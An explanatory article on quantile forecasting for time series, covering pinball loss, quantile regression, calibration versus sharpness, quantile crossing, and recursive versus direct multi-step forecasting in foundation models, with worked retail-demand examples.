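# Quantile forecasting for time series: building quantile targets and checking calibration

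## What a quantile forecast says

A quantile forecast describes an uncertain future number with a short list of thresholds, each paired with the probability that the number will be at or below it. For tomorrow's demand, the list might give thresholds for probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90%, whereas a point forecast would give a single figure. In time series forecasting, the number belongs to a sequence recorded at regular intervals, such as daily sales, hourly wind speed or quarterly inflation, and the forecaster usually supplies a list for each of several future steps. A handful of quantiles is a compact way to report a probability distribution. Meteorologists, central banks and financial risk managers were already issuing forecasts as probability distributions when Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, set out how to judge them.

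Suppose a shop forecasts daily demand for one product. On Monday evening it issues quantiles for each of the next seven days. For Thursday (day 3), the 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles are 80, 100 and 130 units.

### Reading the numbers

Let Y stand for Thursday's demand. The distribution function F gives, for any number y, the probability that demand ends up at or below y:

F(y) = P(Y ≤ y).

The shop's forecast fixes three points on this curve: F(80) = 0.1, F(100) = 0.5 and F(130) = 0.9. The quantile function Q takes a probability τ, called the quantile level, and returns the threshold, so Q(0.9) = 130. If F rises smoothly, Q is its inverse. But demand comes in whole units, so F rises in steps and may jump from 0.88 to 0.91 without equalling 0.9. The usual convention is then to define Q(τ) as the smallest y for which F(y) ≥ τ.

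Monday evening is the forecast origin, and the shop may use only what it knows by then. The lead is the number of steps from the origin to the day being forecast, which is 3 for Thursday. The horizon is the full set of leads, 1 to 7. Usage varies, and *Prediction Intervals* (Chatfield, 1998) treats "lead time" and "forecasting horizon" as two names for the same number. It also stresses that a forecast needs both that number and its time of issue. This matters because the shop will forecast Thursday again on Wednesday evening, at lead 1 and with two more days of sales, and may well get 90, 103 and 120. Both forecasts can be right, because each describes what was uncertain at its own origin.

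The range from 80 to 130 is a prediction interval. It is the central 80% interval because it leaves 10% of the probability below it and 10% above. The interval does not need to be symmetric around the median. Here, the upper end is 30 units above the median and the lower end is only 20 below, so the shop expects larger surprises on the high side.

A prediction interval gives a range for the next value, while a confidence interval gives a range for a fixed unknown such as average demand. *Choice under uncertainty*, a textbook chapter on demand forecasting, notes that people often confuse the two. In its example, demand follows a normal distribution with mean 500 and standard deviation 20, and the 95% prediction interval runs from 460.8 to 539.2. If someone estimated that mean from 400 independent days, its 95% confidence interval would run only from about 498 to 502. Demand would fall outside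 this narrower range on most days, so a shop could not rely on it to plan stock.

Each interval also covers just one day. Chatfield warns that separate intervals don't give the chance that at least one outcome will fall outside its interval, which is much larger than the chance of a miss on any single day. If all seven of the shop's 80% intervals were correct and the days were independent, all seven outcomes would fall inside their intervals only about 21% of the time (0.8⁷).

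### Why a stock order needs a quantile

A shop has to turn its forecast into an order, and the mean is rarely the right size. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare work through the reasoning one unit at a time, using a shop that buys Christmas ornaments at $55, sells them at $80 and clears leftovers in January at $40. The shop loses $25 in margin on each ornament it is short and $15 on each one left over. Demand is at most 5 with probability 0.20, at most 6 with probability 0.45, at most 7 with probability 0.75, and never more than 8.

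Suppose the shop already plans to buy six ornaments. A seventh sells with probability 0.55, for an expected gain of $13.75, and goes unsold with probability 0.45, for an expected loss of $6.75, so it is worth buying. An eighth sells with probability 0.25. The expected gain falls to $6.25 and the expected loss rises to $11.25, so the shop should stop at seven.

The same comparison works for any demand distribution. Write c_u for the cost of being one unit short and c_o for the cost of having one unit too many. With q units on order, one more is worth buying as long as

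c_u · (1 − F(q)) > c_o · F(q),

which rearranges to F(q) < c_u / (c_u + c_o). The best order is therefore the quantile of demand at level

τ = c_u / (c_u + c_o).

For the ornaments, the ratio is 25/40 = 0.625, and 7 is the smallest number at which F reaches 0.625. Operations researchers call this the newsvendor problem and the ratio the critical fractile.

Suppose the first shop's product sells for $10 and is worthless if unsold. If it costs the shop $1, then c_u is 9, c_o is 1, and the best order for Thursday is the 90% quantile, 130 units. If it costs $5, the two errors are equally expensive and the shop should order the median, 100. If it costs $9, the shop should order the 10% quantile, 80. The forecast is the same in all three cases, but the mean alone would not be enough to work out any of these orders.

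Making only enough to meet mean demand can be expensive. *Choice under uncertainty* describes a baker whose bagels cost 10 cents and sell for $1.50, with leftovers going to charity. Daily demand has a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 80. The critical fractile is 1.40/1.50, or about 93%, so if demand is normally distributed, the baker should make 618 bagels. Under the same assumptions, the expected cost of shortages and leftovers is about $48 a day if the baker makes 500 bagels and about $15.50 if the baker makes 618.

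A quantile is the right answer here because each missing unit adds the same cost as the last, and so does each surplus unit, though the two costs may differ. Gneiting (2011), in *Quantiles as optimal point forecasts*, sets out how the best single-number forecast depends on the penalty for error. If the penalty grows with the square of the error, the best forecast is the mean. If it grows in proportion to the error and equally on both sides, the best forecast is the median. If it grows in proportion but at a different rate on each side, the best forecast is a quantile whose level depends on the two rates. This last penalty is the pinball loss, which forecasters also use to train quantile models.

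*Optimal Feature-Based Newsvendor Policies under Censored Demand* (van der Haar, Willems and colleagues, 2026) extends the stock-order problem to a shop that has information about the day ahead. The best order is then the same quantile of demand *given* that information. But companies often record sales instead of demand, and sales cannot exceed stock. If the shop orders 100 and customers want 130, the record shows 100. Quantiles computed from such records are too low, especially at high levels, because high demand is the most likely to empty the shelf. The paper's method corrects for this by using past order quantities, which the shop knows. It assumes that, given the recorded information, demand does not depend on how much the shop ordered. The running example does not need this correction because it assumes that the shop sees demand itself.

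### Calibration and sharpness

The reliability of an order at the 90% quantile depends on calibration, which is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Over many days, demand should come in at or below the shop's 90% quantile on about nine days in ten, and at or below its 10% quantile on about one in ten. Sharpness is the narrowness of the forecast distributions. An interval from 90 to 115 is twice as sharp as one from 80 to 130 because it is half as wide. Sharpness depends only on the forecasts, so anyone can measure it before the outcome arrives, but calibration, as Gneiting and colleagues stress, depends on both forecasts and outcomes.

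Sharpness without calibration is worthless and easy to get, since the shop could issue 99, 100 and 101 every day. Less obviously, calibration without sharpness can also be nearly worthless, as Gneiting and colleagues show with a simulation. In each of 10,000 rounds, they draw a number μ from a standard normal distribution, then draw the outcome from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance 1. Like today's weather map, μ represents everything anyone could know in advance. An ideal forecaster looks at μ and issues the true distribution. A "climatological" forecaster ignores μ and always issues the long-run distribution of outcomes, which is normal with mean 0 and variance 2. Two other forecasters see μ but distort it.

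| Forecaster | Distribution issued | Outcomes inside the 90% interval | Average width of that interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | Mean μ, variance 1 | 90.0% | 3.29 |
| Climatological | Mean 0, variance 2, every time | 90.7% | 4.65 |
| Unfocused | Half the true distribution, half a copy shifted by 1 up or down | 90.1% | 3.68 |
| Hamill's | At random: shifted up by ½, shifted down by ½, or variance 1.69 | 89.5% | 3.62 |

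All four would pass a check of the 90% interval. But the climatological forecaster's intervals are 41% wider than the ideal ones, and they are systematically wrong in ways that average out. When μ is 1.5, for instance, the outcome falls below this forecaster's median of 0 only about 7% of the time. The shop would be making the same kind of forecast if it issued the same three numbers every day, taken from its whole sales history. Those numbers would be too high on quiet Tuesdays and too low before a holiday, but still calibrated in the long run.

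Gneiting and colleagues therefore argue that a forecaster should maximise the sharpness of the forecast distributions, subject to calibration. They applied this principle to 5,136 forecasts of wind speed two hours ahead at a wind farm on the border of Oregon and Washington. The 90% intervals of a naive method, built from the latest reading and its recent errors, contained 89.2% of outcomes and averaged 7.51 metres per second wide. Those of a standard autoregressive model, which predicts from the site's own past values, contained 90.4% and averaged 6.55. A third method, which also used data from two nearby weather towers, contained 88.4% and averaged 5.31. Its slightly low coverage means that a small part of its advantage in width is overconfidence. With normal tails, widening the intervals by about 5%, to roughly 5.6, would raise coverage to 90%, so most of the gain in sharpness came from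 a better model with more information.

Gneiting and colleagues conjectured that making a forecast as sharp as possible, subject to calibration, is equivalent to issuing the true distribution. They left the conjecture loose on purpose, because whether it holds depends on how strict a notion of calibration one demands. Their own counterexample shows that having correct frequencies on average is not enough. It pairs a volatile situation with a calm one, whose true distributions have variances of 1 and 0.0625. In their construction, a forecaster issues distributions with variances of about 0.63 and 0.16, too narrow for the volatile case and too wide for the calm one. The errors cancel, so every quantile has the right frequency across the pair. This forecaster is therefore calibrated on average but sharper than the ideal one, with a total variance of 0.78 against 1.06.

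*On a conjectured sharpness principle for probabilistic forecasting with calibration* (2009) reported that a form of calibration that singles out the ideal forecaster had not yet been found. *The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle* (2020) recounts that Tsyplakov clarified the terms of the sharpness principle and proved it in 2011. By then, most of the field had already adopted it as a working rule. The counterexample is still a good reason to distrust a narrow forecast when the only evidence for it is correct overall coverage.

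### One outcome per situation

On Thursday, customers ask for 112 units. The median forecast of 100 was 12 units too low, but the shop can't measure the error in its 90% quantile forecast of 130 this way. Demand stayed below 130, as it should nine times in ten. Demand of 140 would also have been consistent with a perfect forecast, since one day in ten should exceed the 90% quantile. The shop can never observe the correct 90% quantile for that Thursday given what was known on Monday, because it gets only one draw from the distribution.

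Quantile forecasting differs from most prediction problems because the true quantile is never observed, even afterwards. Zhao, Ma and Ermon (2020), in *Individual Calibration with Randomized Forecasting*, observe that each situation usually appears at most once in the training data, and that recovering a whole distribution from one value is nearly impossible without strong assumptions. They also prove that where situations never repeat exactly, no test on a finite dataset can establish that a fixed forecasting rule is calibrated case by case. For any test the rule has some chance of passing, there is another possible world in which the rule is badly miscalibrated for individual cases and passes at least as often. For example, each day's demand might have been settled in advance, with values that vary from day to day as if drawn at random. The records would look the same, but intervals that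 appear calibrated in them would be far too wide for each individual day.

Zhao and colleagues propose letting the forecaster draw its quantiles partly at random. The probability statement then covers both the draw and the outcome, and it can hold for every individual case. This guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because averaging several draws into one fixed forecast removes it.

To learn a 90% quantile, a model must combine outcomes from many days that it treats as alike. To check the quantile, the shop must collect many forecasts, say its last hundred at lead 3, and count how often demand was at or below the forecast quantile. Both steps assume that similar situations have similar distributions. Zhao and colleagues note that such assumptions are hard to verify and help less as the number of features describing a situation grows.

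The choice of pool also determines which errors can show up. Suppose demand stays at or below the shop's 90% quantile on 94% of weekdays and 80% of weekend days. The average over a full week is exactly 90%, so the error doesn't show up in a check that pools all days, even though the shop runs out twice as often as intended on weekends. Checking weekdays and weekends separately reveals the error but leaves fewer days in each pool. A year has 104 weekend days, and demand should exceed a correct 90% quantile on about ten of them. A narrower pool, such as rainy Saturdays in December, may have only one or two days a year.

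## Learning quantiles from single outcomes

To learn a quantile from outcomes alone, a forecaster fits the forecasts to past data by making their pinball loss as small as possible. For a forecast q at level τ and an outcome y, this loss equals

τ · (y − q) if y ≥ q, and

(1 − τ) · (q − y) if y < q.

At τ = 0.9, each unit of demand above the forecast adds 0.9 to the pinball loss, and each unit that demand falls below the forecast adds 0.1. If a missing unit costs the shop $9 and a surplus unit costs $1, the shop's total cost in dollars is ten times the pinball loss. At τ = 0.5, the two rates are equal and the loss is half the absolute error.

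Thursday's demand was 112, so the 90% forecast of 130 has a loss of 0.1 × 18 = 1.8. A forecast of 112 would have had zero loss at every quantile level, so the loss can identify the right quantile only when it is averaged over many days.

### Why the average loss finds the quantile

The argument is the one behind the shop's stock order, with τ as the cost of a missing unit and 1 − τ as the cost of a surplus one. Raising q slightly saves τ per unit if the outcome is above q, which has probability 1 − F(q), and costs 1 − τ per unit otherwise. The slope of the expected loss is therefore

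(1 − τ) · F(q) − τ · (1 − F(q)) = F(q) − τ.

The slope is negative when F(q) is below τ and positive when it is above, so the expected loss is smallest at the τ-quantile, where F(q) = τ. If F jumps past τ without equalling it, the minimum is at the jump, in line with the convention for demand in whole units.

The slope depends on how many outcomes lie on each side of q, not on how far they are from it. If demand on one day were 400 instead of 140, the mean would rise, but an 80% quantile of 130 would not change.

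The same reasoning works for a list of past outcomes. For example, we can use it to find the 80% quantile of nine daily demands of 60, 70, 80 and so on up to 140.

| Forecast q | Loss from days above q | Loss from days below q | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 0.8 × 30 = 24 | 0.2 × 210 = 42 | 66 |
| 130 | 0.8 × 10 = 8 | 0.2 × 280 = 56 | 64 |
| 140 | 0 | 0.2 × 360 = 72 | 72 |

The loss is smallest at 130, the eighth of the nine values. Seven values are 78% of the list, which is short of the 80% target, and eight are 89%. With ten outcomes, the loss would be equally low anywhere from the eighth value to the ninth.

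### From one number to a model

A single number q does not use what the shop knows about the day ahead. *Regression Quantiles* (Bassett and Koenker, 1978) showed that the minimisation that gives an ordinary sample quantile extends to a linear model. In this method, called quantile regression, the forecaster replaces q with a formula, b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …, where the x's are features such as temperature or day of the week, and chooses the coefficients with the smallest total pinball loss over past days. A computer can solve this as a linear programme, and at τ = 0.5 it reduces to the older method of minimising absolute errors.

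Suppose the only feature is 1 on weekend days and 0 on weekdays. The total loss then splits into a weekday part and a weekend part, and the fitted forecast for each group is the empirical quantile of that group's outcomes. This would fix the shop's forecast that covered 94% of weekdays and 80% of weekend days. More generally, if a feature marks a group, coverage within that group approaches the stated level as the data grow, provided the number of features stays small relative to the amount of data (Gibbs, Cherian and Candès, 2025, *Correcting the Coverage Bias of Quantile Regression*).

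Pinball loss can also train nonlinear models, such as boosted trees and neural networks. Boosted trees add small decision trees one after another, each correcting the forecast so far, while neural networks adjust their weights in many small steps. In both, an outcome above the forecast pushes it up with strength τ, and an outcome below pushes it down with strength 1 − τ. The pushes cancel when a share τ of outcomes falls below the forecast. At the 90% level, for example, nine days below the forecast push it down with a combined strength of 0.9, and one day above pushes it up with the same strength.

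The simplest way to forecast several quantile levels is to fit one model per level. A neural network can instead predict all the quantiles at once, with a separate output for each level and the rest of the network shared. Training minimizes the pinball loss averaged over the levels. Ma, López-Oriona and colleagues (2026) train a small recurrent network on road traffic this way in *Forecasting Multivariate Time Series under Predictive Heterogeneity*. Another design gives the network the level τ as an input and draws levels at random during training, so that a single network can predict any quantile.

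### Turning point forecasts into quantiles

Organisations that already have several point forecasts can use quantile regression averaging to produce quantile forecasts without replacing them. The method, which Jakub Nowotarski and Rafał Weron introduced for electricity prices, fits a quantile regression with the point forecasts as features and past outcomes as targets, using separate weights for each quantile level. The point forecasts don't need uncertainty estimates, because the regression learns the spread from how far past outcomes fell from them. The top two teams in the price track of a 2014 energy forecasting competition used variants of the method.

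Suppose the shop has two models, which forecast 95 and 105 for Thursday, and the regression on past days has produced these formulas:

- 10% quantile: −20 + 0.5 × 95 + 0.5 × 105 = 80
- 50% quantile: 0.5 × 95 + 0.5 × 105 = 100
- 90% quantile: 6 + 0.2 × 95 + 1.0 × 105 = 130

The weights at the 90% level add up to 1.2, so the upper quantile moves further from the median on busier days. If both models forecast 200, the median is 200 and the 90% quantile is 246.

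### Crossing

The same formulas fail on an unusual day. If the first model forecasts 150 and the second 60, the formulas give 85, 105 and 96. The 90% quantile is now below the median, which is impossible in any probability distribution and which forecasters call crossing.

Separately fitted quantiles are prone to crossing because no fit takes account of the others. Two linear formulas with different slopes must meet somewhere, so separate linear regressions cross for some inputs, though perhaps only for inputs unlike any in the data. Crossing rates vary widely in practice. *A PyTorch Framework for Scalable Non-Crossing Quantile Regression* (2025) reports crossing in more than 80% of observations in hard cases, counting any observation with a neighbouring pair of quantiles out of order. *TabICLv2* (2026) reports that crossing is rare for its model, which is pretrained for prediction from tables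 of data. Combining forecasts can also cause crossing. *CRPS Learning* (2021) points out that a weighted average of properly ordered forecasts may cross if the weights differ by quantile level, but not if each forecast has the same weight at every level.

The simplest remedy is to sort the three numbers in increasing order and reassign them to the levels. Isotonic projection instead finds the ordered list closest to the original in squared distance. For a single crossed pair, it gives both levels the average of the two values. The table shows both methods applied to the odd day, with the pinball loss summed over the three levels for two possible outcomes.

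| Remedy | 10% | 50% | 90% | Loss if demand is 112 | Loss if demand is 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85 | 105 | 96 | 20.6 | 7.6 |
| Sorting | 85 | 96 | 105 | 17.0 | 4.0 |
| Isotonic projection | 85 | 100.5 | 100.5 | 18.8 | 1.8 |

Sorting lowers the summed loss by 3.6 in both columns. Whatever the outcome, swapping a crossed pair lowers this loss by the difference between the levels times the difference between the values, here 0.4 × 9. *Flexible Model Aggregation for Quantile Regression* (2021) states that in general sorting can only improve the summed loss, and *CRPS Learning* recommends always sorting. Isotonic projection lowers the loss less than sorting here if demand falls outside the range from 96 to 105, but can lower it more if demand falls near the middle of that range.

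*A PyTorch Framework for Scalable Non-Crossing Quantile Regression* objects that sorted quantiles no longer minimise the loss used to fit them. Sorting can raise the loss at a single level. With demand of 112, for example, it raises the loss at the median from 3.5 to 8. But the total loss over the levels still falls, so the objection matters little if the forecaster cares about the whole list. *TabICLv2* warns that sorting detaches values from the levels they were predicted for and may distort the shape of the distribution. It still sorts by default, because crossing is rare in its predictions and sorting runs faster than isotonic projection on GPUs.

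However, lower loss does not guarantee better coverage. *Calibrated Multi-Level Quantile Forecasting* (2025) constructs a case in which a method adjusts its 50% and 75% quantiles after each outcome, and sorting them afterwards leaves coverage of 3/8 and 7/8. Sorting has a similar effect on the day with crossed quantiles, when demand of 100 is below the original median of 105 and above the original 90% quantile of 96. It reverses both results. Isotonic projection would change one of them, because it would put both quantiles on the same side of demand.

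A model can also guarantee that its quantiles don't cross by predicting the lowest quantile and then non-negative steps up to the others. For Thursday, it would output 80, then steps of 20 and 30, which give 80, 100 and 130. To keep the steps from going negative, the network passes them through a function such as log(1 + eᶻ), which is positive for every z, so the quantiles stay in order for every input. However, the quantiles then depend on one another, so an error in the lowest one carries through to the rest unless the steps make up for it.

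Softer measures don't guarantee that the quantiles stay in order. Many methods add a penalty for crossing to the training loss, but *Deep Non-Crossing Quantiles through the Partial Derivative* (2022) notes that some quantiles may still cross unless the model is built to increase with τ. De Leon, Prado and Sansó (2026), in *Bayesian Quantile Deep Echo State Networks for Nonlinear Time Series*, fit all the levels jointly and pull the coefficients of neighbouring levels towards each other. In their simulations this produced far fewer crossings than separate fits, but exact order still required one of the remedies above. *An Efficient Multi Quantile Regression Network with Ad Hoc Prevention of Quantile Crossing* (2024) builds sorting into the network, so that training takes it into account.

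For a forecaster with an existing model, sorting is a sensible default because it takes almost no effort, but it only reorders the predicted quantiles. On the odd day, the two models disagree by 90 units, and sorting yields an 80% interval of 85 to 105. That is narrower than Thursday's interval, even though the shop should be less certain on the odd day.

### Does pinball training cause overconfidence?

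Chung, Char and colleagues (2020) argue in *Beyond Pinball Loss* that the loss strikes an arbitrary balance between calibration and sharpness, and that a flexible model can favour sharpness heavily. This is compatible with the derivation above, in which the true quantile is calibrated and minimises the expected loss. The derivation averages over every possible outcome, whereas training averages over a finite number of days, each with only one observed outcome.

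Their proof uses this difference. Suppose a 90% forecast of 130 covers demand on nine days out of ten, and demand on the tenth day is 140. The forecast is calibrated over these ten days, and the tenth day adds 0.9 × 10 = 9 to the loss. If the model raises its forecast to 185 for that day alone, the day adds only 0.1 × 45 = 4.5, but the forecast now covers all ten days, so calibration is worse even though the loss is lower.

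This shows that the two can diverge, though here the forecast became too cautious. A model that adapts to every day in this way becomes overconfident. A network that memorises the ten outcomes can set all its quantiles equal to each day's outcome, which gives zero loss and intervals with no width. *Understanding the Under-Coverage Bias in Uncertainty Estimation* (Bai, Mei and colleagues, 2021) analyses an extreme case, a linear model with far more features than observations. When the noise is symmetric, training ends in memorisation, and the learned quantile covers about half of new outcomes whatever its level.

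Coverage suffers even when the model has the right form and the data outnumber the features. For τ above one half, Bai and colleagues prove that linear quantile regression covers roughly

τ − (τ − ½) · d/n

of new outcomes, where d is the number of features and n the number of observations. The result assumes normally distributed features and a small ratio d/n. With ten observations per feature, a 90% quantile covers about 86%.

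The shortfall comes mainly from errors in the coefficients, which make the forecast too high on some days and too low on others. Suppose demand is normal with a standard deviation of 20, and the 90% forecast is 10 units too high on half the days and 10 too low on the rest. It covers 96.3% of outcomes on the high days and 78.3% on the low days, which averages to 87.3%. Coverage falls even though the errors average to zero, because outcomes become rarer further into the tail, so a forecast that is 10 units too low loses more coverage than one that is 10 too high gains.

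Gibbs and colleagues fitted a linear model of the correct form to 300 simulated observations. With one feature, the 90% quantile missed about 10% of new outcomes, as it should. With 90 features it missed more than 20%, close to the 22% the formula predicts. On six real datasets, none of them a forecasting task, Bai and colleagues found that linear 90% quantiles covered between 88.6% and 90.1% of test outcomes, while a large neural network's quantiles covered between 63.1% and 87.7%. When they froze the network's hidden layers and trained only the last layer, coverage rose to between 87.9% and 89.6%. The loss function was the same throughout, so the flexibility of the model accounts for most of the shortfall in coverage.

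The usual way to limit memorising is to stop training when held-out loss is lowest. Chung and colleagues tested this on synthetic data with a known amount of noise. The held-out pinball loss kept falling while calibration got worse, and at the stopping point the forecasts were narrower than the true noise. They also tried standard complexity penalties on eight small datasets, and the average gap between stated and observed probabilities grew on five. Their network takes τ as an input, and they suggest that smoothing the network also pulls the quantiles at different levels together. That explanation would not apply to models fitted separately for each level.

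The alternative loss has one term for calibration and another for sharpness, with a weight that the user sets. On the eight datasets, it reduced the average calibration gap from 7.3 to 5.5 percentage points. But it did worse on pinball loss, which the true quantile minimises. In a companion test of how to group the training data, the network trained on pinball loss had the lower pinball loss on test data in all eight cases.

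Besides finite data, a restricted model or a changed distribution can cause miscalibration, and more past data would not fix either. A model without a weekend feature may have the right coverage on average but the wrong coverage on weekdays and weekends separately. A changed distribution is worse, because minimizing the loss can only find quantiles of the past. If the shop's demand rises permanently by 10 units after training and its standard deviation stays at 20, even a perfectly learned 90% quantile will cover only 78.3% of days.

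The June 2026 paper *Investigating Calibration Challenges in Probabilistic Electricity Price Forecasting*, by Lettner, El Ashhab and Schäfer, examines the dispute for time series. They forecast hourly European electricity prices a day ahead from the previous 168 hours. They generated several point forecasts from a neural network by switching off random parts of it, then used quantile regression averaging to turn these forecasts into quantiles. They compared pinball loss with the loss proposed by Chung and colleagues on two measures, the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which grades the whole forecast distribution, and the average gap between stated and observed probabilities. Lower is better for both.

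| Training loss | CRPS | Calibration gap |
|---|---|---|
| Pinball | 16.87 | 0.107 |
| Chung and colleagues' loss | 21.74 | 0.273 |
| The same, with training data grouped by weekday and hour | 21.74 | 0.274 |

Pinball loss scored better on both measures, including the one that the other loss targets directly. But the models also differed. The pinball version used a separate linear regression for each hour and level, while the other used a neural network with two hidden layers for each hour. Lettner and colleagues also fixed the weight between calibration and sharpness at one half, whereas Chung and colleagues had tuned it. Any of these choices could explain the difference in scores. Lettner and colleagues suggest that seasonal shifts in prices may undermine the calibration term, but they did not test this.

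They conclude that proper scores, the family to which pinball loss belongs, often favour sharpness at the expense of reliability. Their results show only that training on pinball loss did not produce calibrated forecasts in this case. The gap of 0.107 means that stated and observed probabilities differed by almost 11 percentage points on average. The loss itself may not have caused this gap, since a linear formula that fits poorly or a change in prices could have produced the same result.

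## Producing quantiles over a whole horizon

The shop's forecast covers a week, so its model must produce a set of quantiles for each of seven leads. It can forecast every lead directly from the records available at the origin. Or it can work recursively, forecasting one day, adding that forecast to the records as if it were real demand, and repeating.

### Direct and recursive forecasting

To train a direct model, the shop treats each past evening as a forecast origin and pairs the records available that evening with demand on each of the next seven days. With three quantile levels and seven leads, the model has 21 outputs, and training minimises their average pinball loss. Training fits the lead-7 outputs to demand seven days after each origin, so they reflect the extra uncertainty of forecasting a week ahead without a separate adjustment. On Monday evening, one run of the model produces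 all 21 quantiles.

A recursive model forecasts one day ahead per run. On Monday evening it forecasts Tuesday, adds the forecast to the sales history and runs again for Wednesday, so a week takes seven runs. The same model can forecast any horizon, whereas the direct model stops at lead 7. *Deep Time-Series Forecasting in 10 Years* (2026), a survey, notes that recursion accumulates errors and takes more computing as the horizon grows. Direct forecasting does poorly at capturing how outcomes at different leads depend on one another. Many models combine the two methods, forecasting a block of steps directly and then recursing from block to block.

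Time series foundation models, which developers pretrain on many series to forecast new ones without further training, now tend to use direct forecasting. According to *Dynamic Multi-Step Decoding for Time-Series Foundation Models* (2026), two of the best known, Chronos-2 and TimesFM, recurse only when the user asks for a horizon longer than their maximum output. *Timestral* (2026) describes a family of models that leads three public benchmarks. These models keep future steps separate from the encoded history, so they can train on longer horizons without hiding any of that history.

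*Kairos* (2025) measures how much recursion reduces accuracy. The model forecasts 128 steps per round and feeds back its median. In rounds two to five, its mean absolute error was 9.8% to 14.9% higher than when it received the true values instead, and the gap did not grow steadily from round to round. Some of this gap is unavoidable, because the true values contain information that no forecaster has at the forecast origin. The test also covers only the median, and a recursive model can have a good median while its other quantiles are badly wrong.

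### Why feeding back the median is not enough

Suppose demand was 100 on Monday and changes each day by a random amount drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 10. The correct 90% quantile for Tuesday is 112.8. Wednesday's demand includes two changes, so its standard deviation is 10 × √2 = 14.1 and its 90% quantile is 118.1. By the following Monday, seven changes have accumulated and the 90% quantile is 133.9.

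Suppose a recursive model's one-day forecasts are perfect. If it feeds back its median, it treats 100 as the certain value for Tuesday. Its Wednesday forecast then includes only one day's uncertainty, so the 90% quantile is 112.8 again. The same thing happens every day, and by lead 7 the model's 80% interval covers only 37% of outcomes.

Liu, Aksu and colleagues (2025), in *Moirai 2.0*, propose branching over the quantiles instead. Their model outputs nine quantiles, at levels from 10% to 90%. The method works as follows:

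1. Forecast nine quantiles for the first step.
2. Make nine copies of the history and add a different quantile to each.
3. Run the model on every copy, which gives 9 × 9 = 81 candidate values for the next step.
4. Take the nine quantiles of those 81 candidates as the forecast, and return to step 2.

Without step 4, the number of histories would multiply by nine at every step.

A third option is to sample trajectories. The model draws one random value from its forecast for Tuesday, adds it to the history, draws a value for Wednesday given that history, and continues to the end of the week. It repeats this process perhaps 100 times. The 90% quantile for any day is the 90th lowest of that day's 100 values.

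| Method | 90% quantile, lead 1 | Lead 2 | Lead 3 | Lead 7 | Coverage of the 80% interval at lead 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct forecast | 112.8 | 118.1 | 122.2 | 133.9 | 80% |
| Feeding back the median | 112.8 | 112.8 | 112.8 | 112.8 | 37% |
| Branching over nine quantiles | 112.8 | 113.7 | 115.5 | 115.5 | 44% |

Sampled trajectories would match the top row apart from random error. Branching recovers surprisingly little here because the values it feeds back run only from the 10% quantile to the 90% quantile, so the most extreme fifth of outcomes never enters the next step. Each time the results are reduced to nine quantiles, the tails are trimmed again, and from the third day this trimming cancels all the uncertainty that a new day adds. The example is harsh because it branches every day and demand never drifts back to a normal level. Moirai 2.0 forecasts many steps per round,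 so it trims far less often.

Sampling can lose information about the tails too if the model outputs only nine quantiles. The forecaster then has to interpolate between the quantiles and assume a shape for the distribution beyond them.

The methods also differ in how many model runs they need. For a forecast of 256 steps in blocks of 64, feeding back the median takes four runs. Branching takes 28, one for the first block and nine for each of the other three. Using 100 trajectories takes 301. In blocks of 16, the counts are 16, 136 and 1,501.

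Liu and colleagues tested branching on GIFT-Eval, a benchmark of 97 forecasting tasks. Adding it to an otherwise identical model improved the CRPS from 0.553 to 0.533. Among the foundation models they compared, the final Moirai 2.0 model ranked fourth on short horizons, sixth on medium ones and eighth on long ones, so branching did not remove the difficulty with longer horizons.

### Branching and trajectories over 256 steps

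Adler, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, compared branching against 100 sampled trajectories on forecasts 256 steps long. They ran three foundation models, Chronos-Bolt, TimesFM and Moirai 2.0, with block lengths between 16 and 128 steps. The data were hourly counts of online reviews, daily shop sales, glucose readings taken every five minutes and daily crime reports. They measured overconfidence by averaging how far coverage fell below the nominal level for the central 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% intervals.

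All the recursive forecasts were overconfident. With branching, the average shortfall often exceeded 15 percentage points for blocks of 16 or 32 steps, and it fell steeply as the blocks got longer. On 64-step forecasts of the same data, which need no recursion, the same measure stayed within 5 points of zero for all three models. At equal block lengths, the gap between stated and observed probabilities was generally smaller with trajectories than with branching, but trajectories needed about eleven times as many runs.

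Adler and colleagues describe two ways recursion makes forecasts worse. Errors compound from block to block, and shorter blocks require more rounds. The models also treat the steps within a block as independent, so a sampled block is more jagged than real data and distorts later forecasts when it becomes part of the history. This second problem gets worse with longer blocks. Calibration improved with block length, so compounding seems to have mattered more in these tests. The trimmed tails in the shop's example may explain some of branching's extra overconfidence.

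Two other models, TiRex and YingLong, forecast all 256 steps without feeding their own predictions back in as inputs. Their forecasts tended to be better calibrated than the recursive ones, were not clearly overconfident or underconfident, and needed much less computing. This is evidence for direct forecasting, but TiRex and YingLong also differ from the other three models in architecture and training, which could also have contributed to these results.

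### Four forms of output

How to get quantiles from a model depends on the form of its output. *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) sorts foundation models into four groups. The table shows what a model from each group might output for Thursday at the shop.

| Form | Example output | 90% quantile | Recent model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parametric density | Normal, mean 100, standard deviation 20 | 100 + 1.28 × 20 = 125.6 | Toto 1.0 |
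| Probabilities over bins | 15% for 60–80, 35% for 80–100, 30% for 100–120, 15% for 120–140, 5% for 140–160 | 120 + 20 × (0.10 / 0.15) = 133.3 | TabPFN-TS |
| Direct quantiles | 80, 100 and 130 | 130 | Chronos-2, Moirai 2.0 |
| Sampled trajectories | 100 possible weeks | 90th lowest of the 100 values for Thursday | Sundial |

A parametric model outputs the parameters of a chosen family of distributions and is trained to give high probability density to the outcome. For a normal distribution, the quantile has a simple formula. *This Time is Different* (Cohen, Khwaja and colleagues, 2025) presents Toto 1.0, a model built to forecast monitoring data from computer systems. It outputs a mixture of Student's t distributions, which have heavier tails than the normal. A mixture has no such formula, so to find the 0.9 quantile, software has to search for the value at which F reaches 0.9 or estimate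 it from random draws.

To get a quantile from bins, the user adds up their probabilities from the left until the total reaches the desired level. In the example, the first three bins hold 80% and the fourth holds another 15%, so the 90% quantile lies two thirds of the way through the fourth. This calculation assumes that probability is spread evenly within each bin, as in TabPFN-TS. Bins can represent distributions with two peaks or a long tail, but their width limits the detail.

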